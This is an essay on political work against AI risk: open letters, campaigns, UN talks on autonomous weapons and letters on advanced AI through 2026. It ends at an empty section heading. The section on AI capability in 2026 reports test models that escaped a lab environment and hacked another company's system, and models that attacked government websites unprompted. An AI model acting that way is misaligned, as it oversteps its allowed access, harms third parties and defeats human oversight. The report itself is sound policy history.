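# Political work on AI risk: open letters, campaigns and reports to governments

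## What counts as non-technical AI risk work

Some people who think that artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a very large scale try to reduce the danger through technical work on AI systems, while others try to influence the governments, companies and voters who decide which systems get built and how they may be used. This political work has been organised since about 2013, which is where *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) begins its survey of letters, boycotts and campaigns by AI researchers. By the end of 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a joint appeal to the US government, and nonprofit groups had asked a Californian court to stop five companies from developing new models.

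### Research, governance and advocacy

Technical safety research is work on AI systems themselves, meant to make them behave as intended or to show when they do not. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, described one such project in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* in 2023. He regards the large models that companies now build as black boxes, and wants to build general-purpose AI that engineers understand rigorously enough to establish what information a system has, what its objectives are and what it will do. The project's main tool is probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason explicitly with uncertain and partial knowledge.

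Governance research is the study of which rules and institutions would reduce AI risk, without campaigning for their adoption. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* sorts such work by the question it answers: what makes the problem hard, who could act on it and with what powers, and which policies they should choose. A governance researcher might ask whether a government that wants more say over AI development should license AI companies or control the supply of specialised chips.

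Advocacy means trying to get a decision-maker or the public to adopt a position, through letters, campaigns, lobbying, elections or lawsuits. Russell has done this too. He initiated *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which an arms manufacturer's chief executive sells tiny armed quadcopters and unknown attackers then use them to kill hundreds of students. It premiered in November 2017 at UN talks in Geneva on such weapons.

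Technical research, governance research and advocacy overlap. *Advanced AI Governance* defines its field as "the study and shaping" of governance systems, which covers both scholars and campaigners. *Part 1: The AI Safety community has four main work groups*, an essay on the field's division of labour, also groups research and policy advocacy under governance. An open letter can call for technical research. World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015) describes one that Stuart Russell drafted in January 2015, which recommended more work on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". Russell (2023) also begins *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, which he wrote to advise US senators, by saying that he is "primarily an AI researcher". A workable test is whether there is a request. A paper that ends with a finding is research, but an author who takes that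 same paper to a minister and asks for a law is engaged in advocacy.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Political work on AI risk has mostly addressed two dangers: autonomous weapons, and advanced AI that escapes human control or reaches people who would misuse it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The weapon's sensors detect a heat pattern, for example, its software compares the pattern with a stored target profile, and it attacks if the two match. As the Turkish news channel Anews explains, the person who activates the weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

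The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely tied to the laws of war, worries especially about weapons that target people. Those laws protect wounded or surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which a machine set to attack people would not pose a significant risk of violations. Objects are less of a problem if they are military by nature. A tank remains a military target, but a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may no longer be one when the weapon finds it. Russell objects that if nobody has to steer each weapon, one person can launch millions of them, which makes them weapons of mass destruction. Some governments reply that existing law is adequate, and major military powers, reportedly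 including the United States and Russia, have opposed an immediate start to treaty negotiations.

States debate this under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. A Group of Governmental Experts drawn from CCW states has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. The CCW operates by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that nearly all the others support. Anews reports that in October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate these weapons. A month later, the CCW's review conference agreed only that the experts would continue their work for two more years.

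Campaigners want a standard of meaningful human control, under which a person keeps real judgement over each attack. Article 36 (2016), the British organisation that coined the phrase, bases the standard on two premises in a background paper for a CCW meeting. The first is that people broadly reject machines applying force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any sense that matters. Human control therefore has to be substantial, and "meaningful" is a placeholder for how substantial.

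Article 36 then lists what control depends on: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings; timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene; and a framework of accountability. It adds that, in equally complex surroundings, a commander can foresee less, and so control less, the larger the area in which a weapon operates and the longer it operates there. The words "each attack" also matter, because the law requires commanders to judge attacks case by case. If a commander could release a swarm for a month and call that one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover every strike that month.

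States have not agreed on what "meaningful human control" requires. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) describes this as a usual consequence of broad political support, and Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* also finds no clear and enforceable standard. The experts' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), instead uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In 2016, Article 36 had preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate", because "appropriate" ties the standard to circumstances, but it also held that any adjective stays vague until states specify what control consists of. The draft begins to do this with limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and a means of deactivating the weapon in time. But it says that states "should" take these measures, and the main dispute is how binding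 they would be. Turkey told the experts in September 2026, according to an automatic UN transcript, that the references to human judgement and control set no legal standard beyond existing law.

### Loss of control and misuse

The other danger comes from AI that nobody built as a weapon. It centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them, and on superintelligence, a possible future AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who fear this danger often speak of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A disaster from which humanity fully recovers is not existential in this sense, however many people it kills.

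At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell spoke of AI systems taking control, with human civilisation as collateral damage, according to The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. He does not claim to know exactly how this would happen. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says people may be no better able to picture it than chimpanzees are to picture nuclear weapons. The comparison explains why accounts of the danger lack detail, but it is not evidence that the danger is real, and it makes the claim hard to test. Russell relies instead on the testimony of the people who build the systems. He answers the suspicion that they exaggerate to raise share prices by saying that the computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, before there were any technology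 companies with shares to sell. Russell also says that President Trump believes the whole story is a hoax.

Misuse requires only a person who wants to do harm. In Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell warns that users could strip the safeguards from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and use them to create biological weapons. Nobody can recall the software once it is released, he says. He thinks such models could be powerful enough within a year to pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people. One safeguard he suggests is a security lock, built into chips at the factory, that users cannot remove. Engineers would have to design it, and somebody would have to get every relevant chipmaker to install it.

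Political work matters at that second step, and the same holds for loss of control. Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would each like to disarm but cannot do it alone, because their investors would fire them. If he is right, persuading one company to be careful achieves little, and the people to persuade are those who can bind all the companies at once.

### Shared people, different demands

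Many of the same people and groups campaign on both autonomous weapons and AI safety. Russell took up autonomous weapons after an email from Human Rights Watch in 2013, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*. He founded a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley in 2016, and in March 2023 he and more than 30,000 others signed a letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit established in 2014, also works on both. Its page *Our mission* lists advanced AI and "militarized AI" as current concerns. The institute has funded technical safety research and produced *Slaughterbots*, according to its page *About us*. It also funded the collaboration behind Article 36's paper on meaningful human control.

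Belfield describes AI researchers as an epistemic community, political scientists' term for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and a policy aim. Nuclear physicists and climate scientists formed earlier communities of this kind. Belfield treats activism on weapons and AI safety as a single story, and considers the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 a key moment in the AI community's formation.

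Audiences confuse the dangers more easily when the same people warn about them. Russell recalls that at a meeting at West Point in 2016, a senior US defence official announced that experts had ruled out any risk of accidentally creating Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. Russell and his colleagues had been warning of cheap mass killing by machines that do just what their owners want, but the official thought they meant machines that rebel. Russell made *Slaughterbots* because of that remark.

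Weapons campaigners and advocates on advanced AI demand different kinds of rules. Weapons campaigners want rules on the use of force, covering what a machine may attack, where, for how long and under whose judgement. They can build on law that already binds armies. Their rules may also cover development, and the ICRC wants states to ban both developing and using weapons that are triggered by the presence of a person, but such rules apply to a machine because it functions as a weapon. Advocates on advanced AI want rules on building and releasing the technology itself, whatever its purpose. Russell compares this with aeroplanes and medicines, which nobody may sell before showing that they are safe. A 2025 Future of Life Institute statement goes further and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong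 public support. Russell says in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that even this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Advocates on advanced AI have less existing law to build on, and the first three international AI summits produced only voluntary agreements from companies.

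### The instruments

Advocates in both causes use much the same tools, which differ in whom they address and what they ask.

- An open letter is a public statement with a list of signatories, who usually ask a named party to do something. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.
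- A campaign presses governments and the public over years. The coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or escape meaningful human control, and in August it counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text.
- In an official report, experts working for a government or at its invitation recommend policy to ministers and officials. The British government's 2014 report on innovation and risk is an early case.
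- Lobbyists go straight to the people who draft or vote on a rule, often with wording in hand. The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 supplied CCW states with the text of two extra provisions.
- Plaintiffs in a lawsuit ask a judge to order what legislators have not. The nonprofits in Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* rely on California's unfair competition law.

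People who build AI have a further option, since they can refuse to do the work.

### AI capability in late 2026

In 2015 advocates who warned about advanced AI had to argue largely from forecasts, but by late 2026 they could point to events. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* describes how AI models at the leading companies write software, analyse experiments and help to develop their own successors. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Dawn Song, one of the signatories, says that in her evaluations AI agents can already find and exploit weaknesses in real software.

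AI models have also hacked systems without being asked to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports this alongside the employees' letter. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden". When the nonprofits sued in November, their complaint cited AI models that had attacked government websites on their own, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

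## Open letters on autonomous weapons

On 28 July 2015 more than a thousand researchers in AI and robotics published a letter calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Stephen Goose, writing for Human Rights Watch (2015), recalls that more than 270 engineers, computer scientists and roboticists had already asked for a ban in October 2013. The 2015 letter had many more signatories, and much more famous ones, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It was only 437 words long, and Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* called it "more Facebook post than rallying cry".

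### From Buenos Aires to Geneva

The letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to an NPR report on the site of the Boston broadcaster GBH (2015). The launch press release, Robohub's *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), lists Russell among the drafters and quotes Toby Walsh, another organiser and a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales. The Future of Life Institute hosted the text and managed the list of signatories. The letter does not identify its drafters. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) complain in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* that readers cannot tell who wrote the letter from who merely signed it, and they suspect that some tensions in its argument result from negotiation.

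The Future of Life Institute says it checks every signature it publishes, including by email. It marks a name as "verified" only after a further step, such as contacting the person directly or finding a public declaration that they signed. An email check catches someone who signs as Stephen Hawking from a made-up address, but it cannot show that the owner of a real address does AI research.

The organisers released the letter in Buenos Aires at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the field's leading conference. Reporters attended, as did many of the people whose signatures would be influential. Russell presented the letter at the opening press conference and planned a talk for the next day on what a good AI researcher should do about killer robots. The release also fell between two UN meetings. CCW states had discussed autonomous weapons in April, and on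 13 November they were to decide by consensus whether to continue the discussions.

The letter does not mention the UN, but the press release urged the UN to support a ban, and Walsh told the magazine Communications of the ACM that the aim was to "help move the UN talks along". Russell and another signatory, Heather Roff, had already addressed the April meeting, where Russell told delegates that AI researchers were starting to see autonomous weapons as a threat to their reputation. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that lobbied those delegates, then circulated the letter.

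Walsh said in a Future of Life Institute press release, *Killer robots* (2017), that the letter had helped push the issue up the UN's agenda and begin formal talks. States agreed to formal talks in December 2016, but they had taken up the subject in November 2013 and met twice to discuss it before the letter, so the letter at most sped up a process already under way.

### The argument, premise by premise

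The letter begins by defining autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". This includes armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet pre-set criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because people make all the targeting decisions for those. Ganascia and colleagues trace this wording to a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense and object that the drafters shortened it. The Pentagon's definition covers a weapon that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without "further" intervention by an operator, and expressly includes weapons that a human supervisor can override.

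The missing words led to an objection two days after the launch. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, the robotics researcher Jai Galliott (2015) argued that no robot can really kill without human intervention, since people program it and a commander decides to use it. This objection fails under the Pentagon's definition, which depends on whether anyone intervenes after activation. The letter also leaves unclear whether a weapon counts if a supervisor can call it off. The phrase "beyond meaningful human control" presumably exempts some such weapons, but the drafters did not explain it.

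The first premise is that such weapons are feasible, "practically if not legally", within "years, not decades". Russell pointed to sentry robots in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, which he said could track a person from two miles away and could be switched to fire without human approval. Ganascia and colleagues thought the forecast far too confident. Recognition software of the time matched sensor signals to stored signatures of large objects, such as tanks and radars, and could not detect civilians standing next to them. The group also asked how a machine could pick out fighters who wear no uniform, or tell child soldiers from children playing at war, when people cannot do so from the same photographs.

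These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could soon build an autonomous weapon that obeys the laws of war. But the signatories were forecasting weapons that are easier to build. A weapon that often kills the wrong people is still feasible, and the buyers the signatories feared most would not mind its errors. Ganascia and colleagues acknowledge that people who wage dirty wars may not care about precision.

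The signatories also argue that if any major military power pushes ahead with developing autonomous weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable". They don't explain why, but Goose says that once one country has the weapons, others may feel that they have to follow in order to defend themselves. The letter mentions the dispute over whether replacing soldiers with machines is good because it saves the owner's troops or bad because it makes going to war easier, but it sets this aside and bases its case on where the arms race would end.

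The signatories say an arms race would make autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, armed quadcopters need no rare and expensive material, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. The signatories expect that the weapons would eventually reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing.

Ganascia and colleagues accept that an arms race is probable and that cheap spread is possible, but call the two "jointly implausible". They reason that if only major powers can afford to develop the weapons, the weapons will be too expensive to spread quickly, much as nuclear weapons stayed within a few countries. But software that costs a fortune to develop, such as a target-recognition program, may cost almost nothing to copy, and the critics themselves allow that some weapons might be easy to replicate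 once the technology exists. Their stronger objection is that civilian technology companies are now ahead of military industry. If so, the parts for such weapons may become cheap even if no major power starts a race, and a ban on military development would not stop them from spreading.

The signatories conclude from these premises that the race should be prevented by a ban. That follows only if a ban would work, and the letter relies on precedent for this. Chemists and biologists supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and physicists supported those against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. Ganascia and colleagues answer that German and French chemists developed mustard gas and phosgene during the First World War, and that the ban came from public horror at their use, not from scientists. The signatories also wanted a ban because they feared that if some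 of their colleagues built weapons, a public backlash would deprive society of the field's benefits.

### How to read the signature counts

Published counts of the letter's signatories range from about a thousand to more than 34,000. Most are correct for a particular date and definition of "signatory". The table uses the press release; a 2015 post by the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, in *Open letter on AI weapons*; the copy of the letter circulated by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015); the campaign's web page *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015); and the critics' paper.

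| Date of count | AI and robotics researchers | Other signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2015 | over 1,000 | nearly 1,000 | Robohub |
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 | Tegmark |
| Undated later copy | 2,981 | 17,190 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | over 17,000 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| 2018 | over 3,700 | over 20,000 | Ganascia and colleagues |

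Researchers made up about half of the signatories at the launch and about 13% a day later. During that day, after press coverage that focused on Musk, Hawking and other celebrities, about 700 researchers and 10,000 other people signed. The researchers' share has since stayed near 15%. Reporters often failed to distinguish researchers from other signatories. Computer Weekly's *Technology experts warn of dangers of artificial intelligence arms race* credited the letter to "more than 12,000 technology experts", but only 2,051 of them had signed as AI and robotics researchers.

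The campaign's web page carries the launch date, but its updated text opens with a count of more than 3,000 researchers, which the letter reached only months later. More than half of the researchers who had signed by January 2016 did so by the day after the launch. The number then grew slowly, reportedly reaching about 4,500 researchers by 2020. The Future of Life Institute now shows a single total of 34,378 signatures.

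The number of signatures doesn't show how many researchers saw the letter and declined to sign. The letter states that "most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons", which may well be true, but establishing it would take a survey. The names are better evidence than the totals. They include 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations, as well as Hassabis and 21 of his staff. In *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the philosopher Peter Asaro compares the signatories with Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and the nine others who warned of nuclear war in 1955, because both warnings came from the people who knew most about the technology. Einstein and his co-signatories, however, wrote ten years after Hiroshima, when the effects of the weapon were already known.

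### The founders' letter, the pledge and the film

The Group of Governmental Experts was due to hold its first meeting on 21 August 2017, but the meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their UN contributions. Walsh released a second letter at that year's IJCAI in Melbourne, timed to coincide with the meeting's planned date. This time the signatories were 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries. Within days the number had risen to 126 from 28 countries, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*.

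The founders' letter added a commercial perspective. Until then Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm, had been the only company to call formally for a ban. The founders wrote as people whose products others might turn into weapons, and they offered their engineers' advice to the diplomats. Their request was vaguer than the 2015 letter's. Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) implores states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" and does not use the word "ban", but the press release said the founders had urged the UN to ban the weapons. Fortune (2017) noticed the difference and called the letter "more circumspect". Because a vague request is easier to sign, a signature on the letter does not necessarily show support for a ban.

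In July 2018, at the next IJCAI, in Stockholm, the Future of Life Institute announced a pledge. Its signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Conn's *About the LAWS Pledge* (2018) reports that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch, including Google DeepMind. The earlier letters had asked governments to act. According to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), this was the first time the people involved had individually promised not to develop the weapons. They still called for international law, but could keep their promise without waiting for it.

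The pledge binds only those who sign it, and nobody is responsible for checking that they keep it. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had already questioned the value of such refusals in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM. Arkin argued that any worthwhile research will end up in some military system, so researchers cannot escape responsibility by refusing money from a particular source. His argument is a fair warning to computer vision researchers who think signing the pledge frees them of responsibility, but it is a weaker objection to a company that refuses to build the weapons themselves.

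Russell's film *Slaughterbots* illustrated the danger with tiny armed quadcopters. Russell appears at the end to warn that the film shows "the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2017). The film had more than two million views within six weeks of its premiere in November 2017.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that the film was great propaganda but failed as an argument. He agreed that the technology exists, but said the plot also depends on four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes: governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody will have an effective defence, governments will fail to keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and terrorists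 will be able to launch large coordinated attacks. He rated these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

Russell's argument that one person could launch millions of such weapons bears on the last of these assumptions. If the machines coordinate themselves, a terrorist group needs less skill to mount a large attack. The US Department of Defense had already tested an unarmed swarm of more than 100 micro-drones in 2016, according to Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*. Scharre's objection about defences still stands, because a film in which nets and jammers stopped most of the drones would have frightened fewer people.

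### A ban that nobody can enforce

Galliott called UN bans "virtually useless" and told doubters to ask anyone who had lost a leg to a recently laid mine. Walsh replied in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, published in The Conversation. Walsh pointed out that states have destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines since the treaty against them, and that no army uses blinding lasers, although China and the United States had both developed them before the ban. Walsh also argued that stigma limits a weapon's use even where states break or refuse to join a treaty. Tegmark made the same case about biological weapons in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), saying that although some states cheated, nearly all biotechnology funding is civilian.

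A more careful version of the objection came from Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marine. His *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* argues that, unless a weapon is wrong in itself, a country is justified in giving it up only if its rivals and enemies will too. That might happen with expensive systems, because few states can build them and others can see the factories and tests. Simpson thought it "deeply implausible" for weapons that people can build in a basement.

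The letter's own premise weakens its case for a ban, because it suggests a ban would be hard to verify. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but the signatories argued that autonomous weapons need no comparable material. A legal drone may differ from an illegal one only by a software update. Walsh's precedents do not fully resolve this problem, since mines and blinding lasers are distinct objects that a state can count and destroy.

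Simpson's account of the Kalashnikov, however, supports the case for a ban. Simpson says the rifle spread largely because the Soviet Union armed its favoured insurgents with it, and because Soviet stocks leaked out after the collapse. If the black market is supplied by state mass production, a treaty that stopped states from mass-producing autonomous weapons would make them much scarcer, even though it could not stop a determined person with a workshop from building one. Such a ban would be worth having, but it would achieve less than the signatories hoped.

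### Whether machines would spare civilians

Arkin opposed a ban on humanitarian grounds. Soldiers have always killed civilians out of fear, anger or error, and Arkin thought machines could eventually do better. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. It can combine information from more sensors than a person can, and it does not panic or take revenge. Arkin wanted a moratorium until researchers knew whether robots could do better, followed by their use alongside human soldiers in narrow missions such as countering snipers. The journalist Evan Ackerman went further in an article quoted in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, asking whether we are obliged to develop armed robots if they could reduce casualties, as self-driving cars may reduce road deaths.

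Goose doubted that a machine could ever judge a person's intentions, or weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, as the law requires. Goose admitted that nobody could prove whether engineers would succeed or fail, but warned that once the weapons had spread it would be too late to take them back. Vardi was sceptical of both Goose and Arkin in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the editorial that introduced their exchange. Vardi thought Arkin might be right about what is technically possible, but expected the protection of civilians to remain a minor goal because military designers mainly try to make weapons more lethal.

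Arkin and the signatories were largely talking about different users. Arkin had in mind a well-designed weapon used by an army that wants to obey the law, while the signatories were thinking of whoever gets hold of it later. Both could be right, in which case the disagreement is about whether the first army can have its weapon without everyone else getting carelessly made copies, a question Arkin's article does not address.

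### What "offensive" means

Galliott also pointed out that navies have long used weapons that meet the letter's definition. Ships carry automatic guns that detect, track and destroy incoming missiles, and nobody objects, because the guns fire far out at sea, where there are few civilians. Walsh replied that these guns are defensive and that the letter asks for a ban only on offensive weapons. The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* noted that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made no such exception.

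The drafters never defined "offensive". Simpson argued that no one could define it usefully, because a country that expects attacks by swarms of drones will need its own swarm to stop them, and whether the software looks for machines or people is "a matter of detail". The letter's ban might not have covered the organisers' favourite example, the Korean sentry robot, which both Russell and Walsh cited as proof that machines could already kill on their own. A gun that guards a border is defensive on any ordinary reading, and Arkin listed guarding a border among the acceptable tasks.

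The 2018 pledge makes a better distinction by covering only "lethal" autonomous weapons. Its press release explains that "lethal" implies killing a human, so systems that only defend against other weapons do not count. This exempts the ship's gun but still covers the sentry robot. It does not answer Simpson's point that the same drone could hunt either weapons or people after a change of software.

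### The predictions and the wars since 2022

The forecast that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years has held up. In spring 2022, less than seven years after the letter, Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that such weapons existed and that armies were already using them in some conflicts. Russell had his own forecast to defend, but the critics' forecast fared worse. Ganascia and colleagues had thought that formal difficulties in getting a machine to judge proportionality and intent might delay the weapons indefinitely. Armies used the weapons before anyone had solved those difficulties.

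Russell counted more than a dozen nations working on highly capable autonomous weapons for use in the air, on land and at sea. This suggests an arms race, although the number alone does not show that one country's programme caused another's.

The letter's prediction that autonomous weapons would become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow is half right so far. In the first years of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine, both armies used cheap armed drones in enormous numbers, so the signatories were right about cost. But people steered most of those drones by remote control, and the letter explicitly excludes remotely piloted drones. Jamming gives both sides a reason to let software fly the last stretch after the pilot has chosen a target. A drone used this way falls between the letter's categories of autonomous and remotely piloted weapons, because a person selects the target but the drone finishes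 the attack alone.

The signatories' worst fears concern terrorists, dictators and warlords, so a war between two states is a poor test of those fears. The signatories didn't say when the fears would come true, only that it was "a matter of time". Simpson expected that low-end autonomous weapons could be in the wrong hands within 20 years, by 2035.

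## Open letters on advanced AI

Between 2015 and 2026, people worried about advanced AI published five prominent open letters, each with a different request, from more research to an outright prohibition. They had no target as definite as the type of machine that weapons campaigners could ask to ban in 2015. Their requests depended heavily on whom they wanted to sign.

### The price of a demand

Each claim or demand in an open letter can give someone a reason not to sign it. One researcher may fear advanced AI but doubt that a pause would help, while another may want a pause but not one enforced by governments. To get both signatures, the drafter has to limit the letter to what they agree on. If that is very little, signing commits nobody to anything, and a minister who reads the letter learns that many intelligent people are worried but not what to do about it.

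Yann LeCun signed the January 2015 letter on research priorities when he was head of AI research at Facebook. In March 2023 he rejected the call for a six-month pause, saying he disagreed with its premise. A letter can also lose signatories who want stronger demands. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects superintelligence to kill everyone, did not sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little.

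| Letter | Request | Addressee | Conditions | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Nobody by name | None | Over 8,000 in the end |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, then governments if the labs do not act | At least six months; public, verifiable, with all key actors taking part | Over 30,000 in the end |
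| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody by name | None | Over 350 at launch |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Nobody by name | Until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Over 800 at launch, later over 100,000 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | The US government | None | 1,134 on the first day |

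The strongest demand in the table has the most signatures because any member of the public could sign it. The totals therefore don't show the trade-off between how much a letter demands and who will sign it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of them. None of the three signed the pause letter or the 2025 prohibition, either of which would have stopped work central to their businesses.

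### Research first, then a pause

The request in Russell's 2015 letter was the easiest to accept, because researchers could sign without believing that AI was dangerous, and many would have found their own specialism among the research topics proposed in an attached document. The Future of Life Institute published the letter after a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AI researchers together with people who were worried about AI research. The proposed topics included verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (ensuring that a system that meets its specification doesn't still behave badly), security against attack, and control (keeping the ability to correct a running system).

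Within days of the letter, Elon Musk, one of the signatories, gave the institute $10 million for such research, and in July the institute announced grants totaling about $7 million to 37 teams. But Musk had attended the conference and was already an adviser to the institute, so the letter and the donation both seem to have come out of the conference, rather than one causing the other.

The institute made a much stronger demand in March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model. Its new letter called on all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture.

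The letter asked for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but outsiders could not tell which systems those were, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. If that was true, the leading company was already doing roughly what the signatories wanted, for its own reasons. An early version of the list of signatories included LeCun, who had not signed, and the institute stopped displaying new names until its staff had caught up with checking them.

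No leading lab announced a pause. Musk had incorporated a competitor, xAI, two weeks before the letter became public, and launched it in July. Governments did become more active on AI. The White House invited the heads of the main labs to a meeting in May and obtained voluntary safety commitments from them in July, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October. None of these measures included a pause. They followed the letter, but they also followed the release of ChatGPT, which had made AI a common topic of conversation, and American officials had already published a framework for managing AI risks in January.

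### One sentence on extinction

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, took the opposite approach with a 22-word statement that proposed no policies. In the statement, published on 30 May 2023, the signatories say that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a long list of policies would have diluted the message.

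The centre said it wanted to create common knowledge, which exists when everyone in a group knows something and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who privately fears a disaster may keep quiet if colleagues seem unworried, and the colleagues may be quiet for the same reason. A public list of names ends this silence by showing who else is worried, even if it contains no request.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, signed this statement but not the pause letter. He was still working at Google in March and did not want to criticise the companies publicly until he had resigned. The decision to sign therefore depends on a person's job as well as on the wording of the demand, since an employee has more to lose than a professor.

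Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement out to the European Parliament in September 2023. That is good evidence that it reached her, but her Commission had already proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out, and announced an international summit on AI safety a week after it. The statement may have made the summit easier to justify, but the talks behind the summit were already under way.

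### A prohibition with an exit

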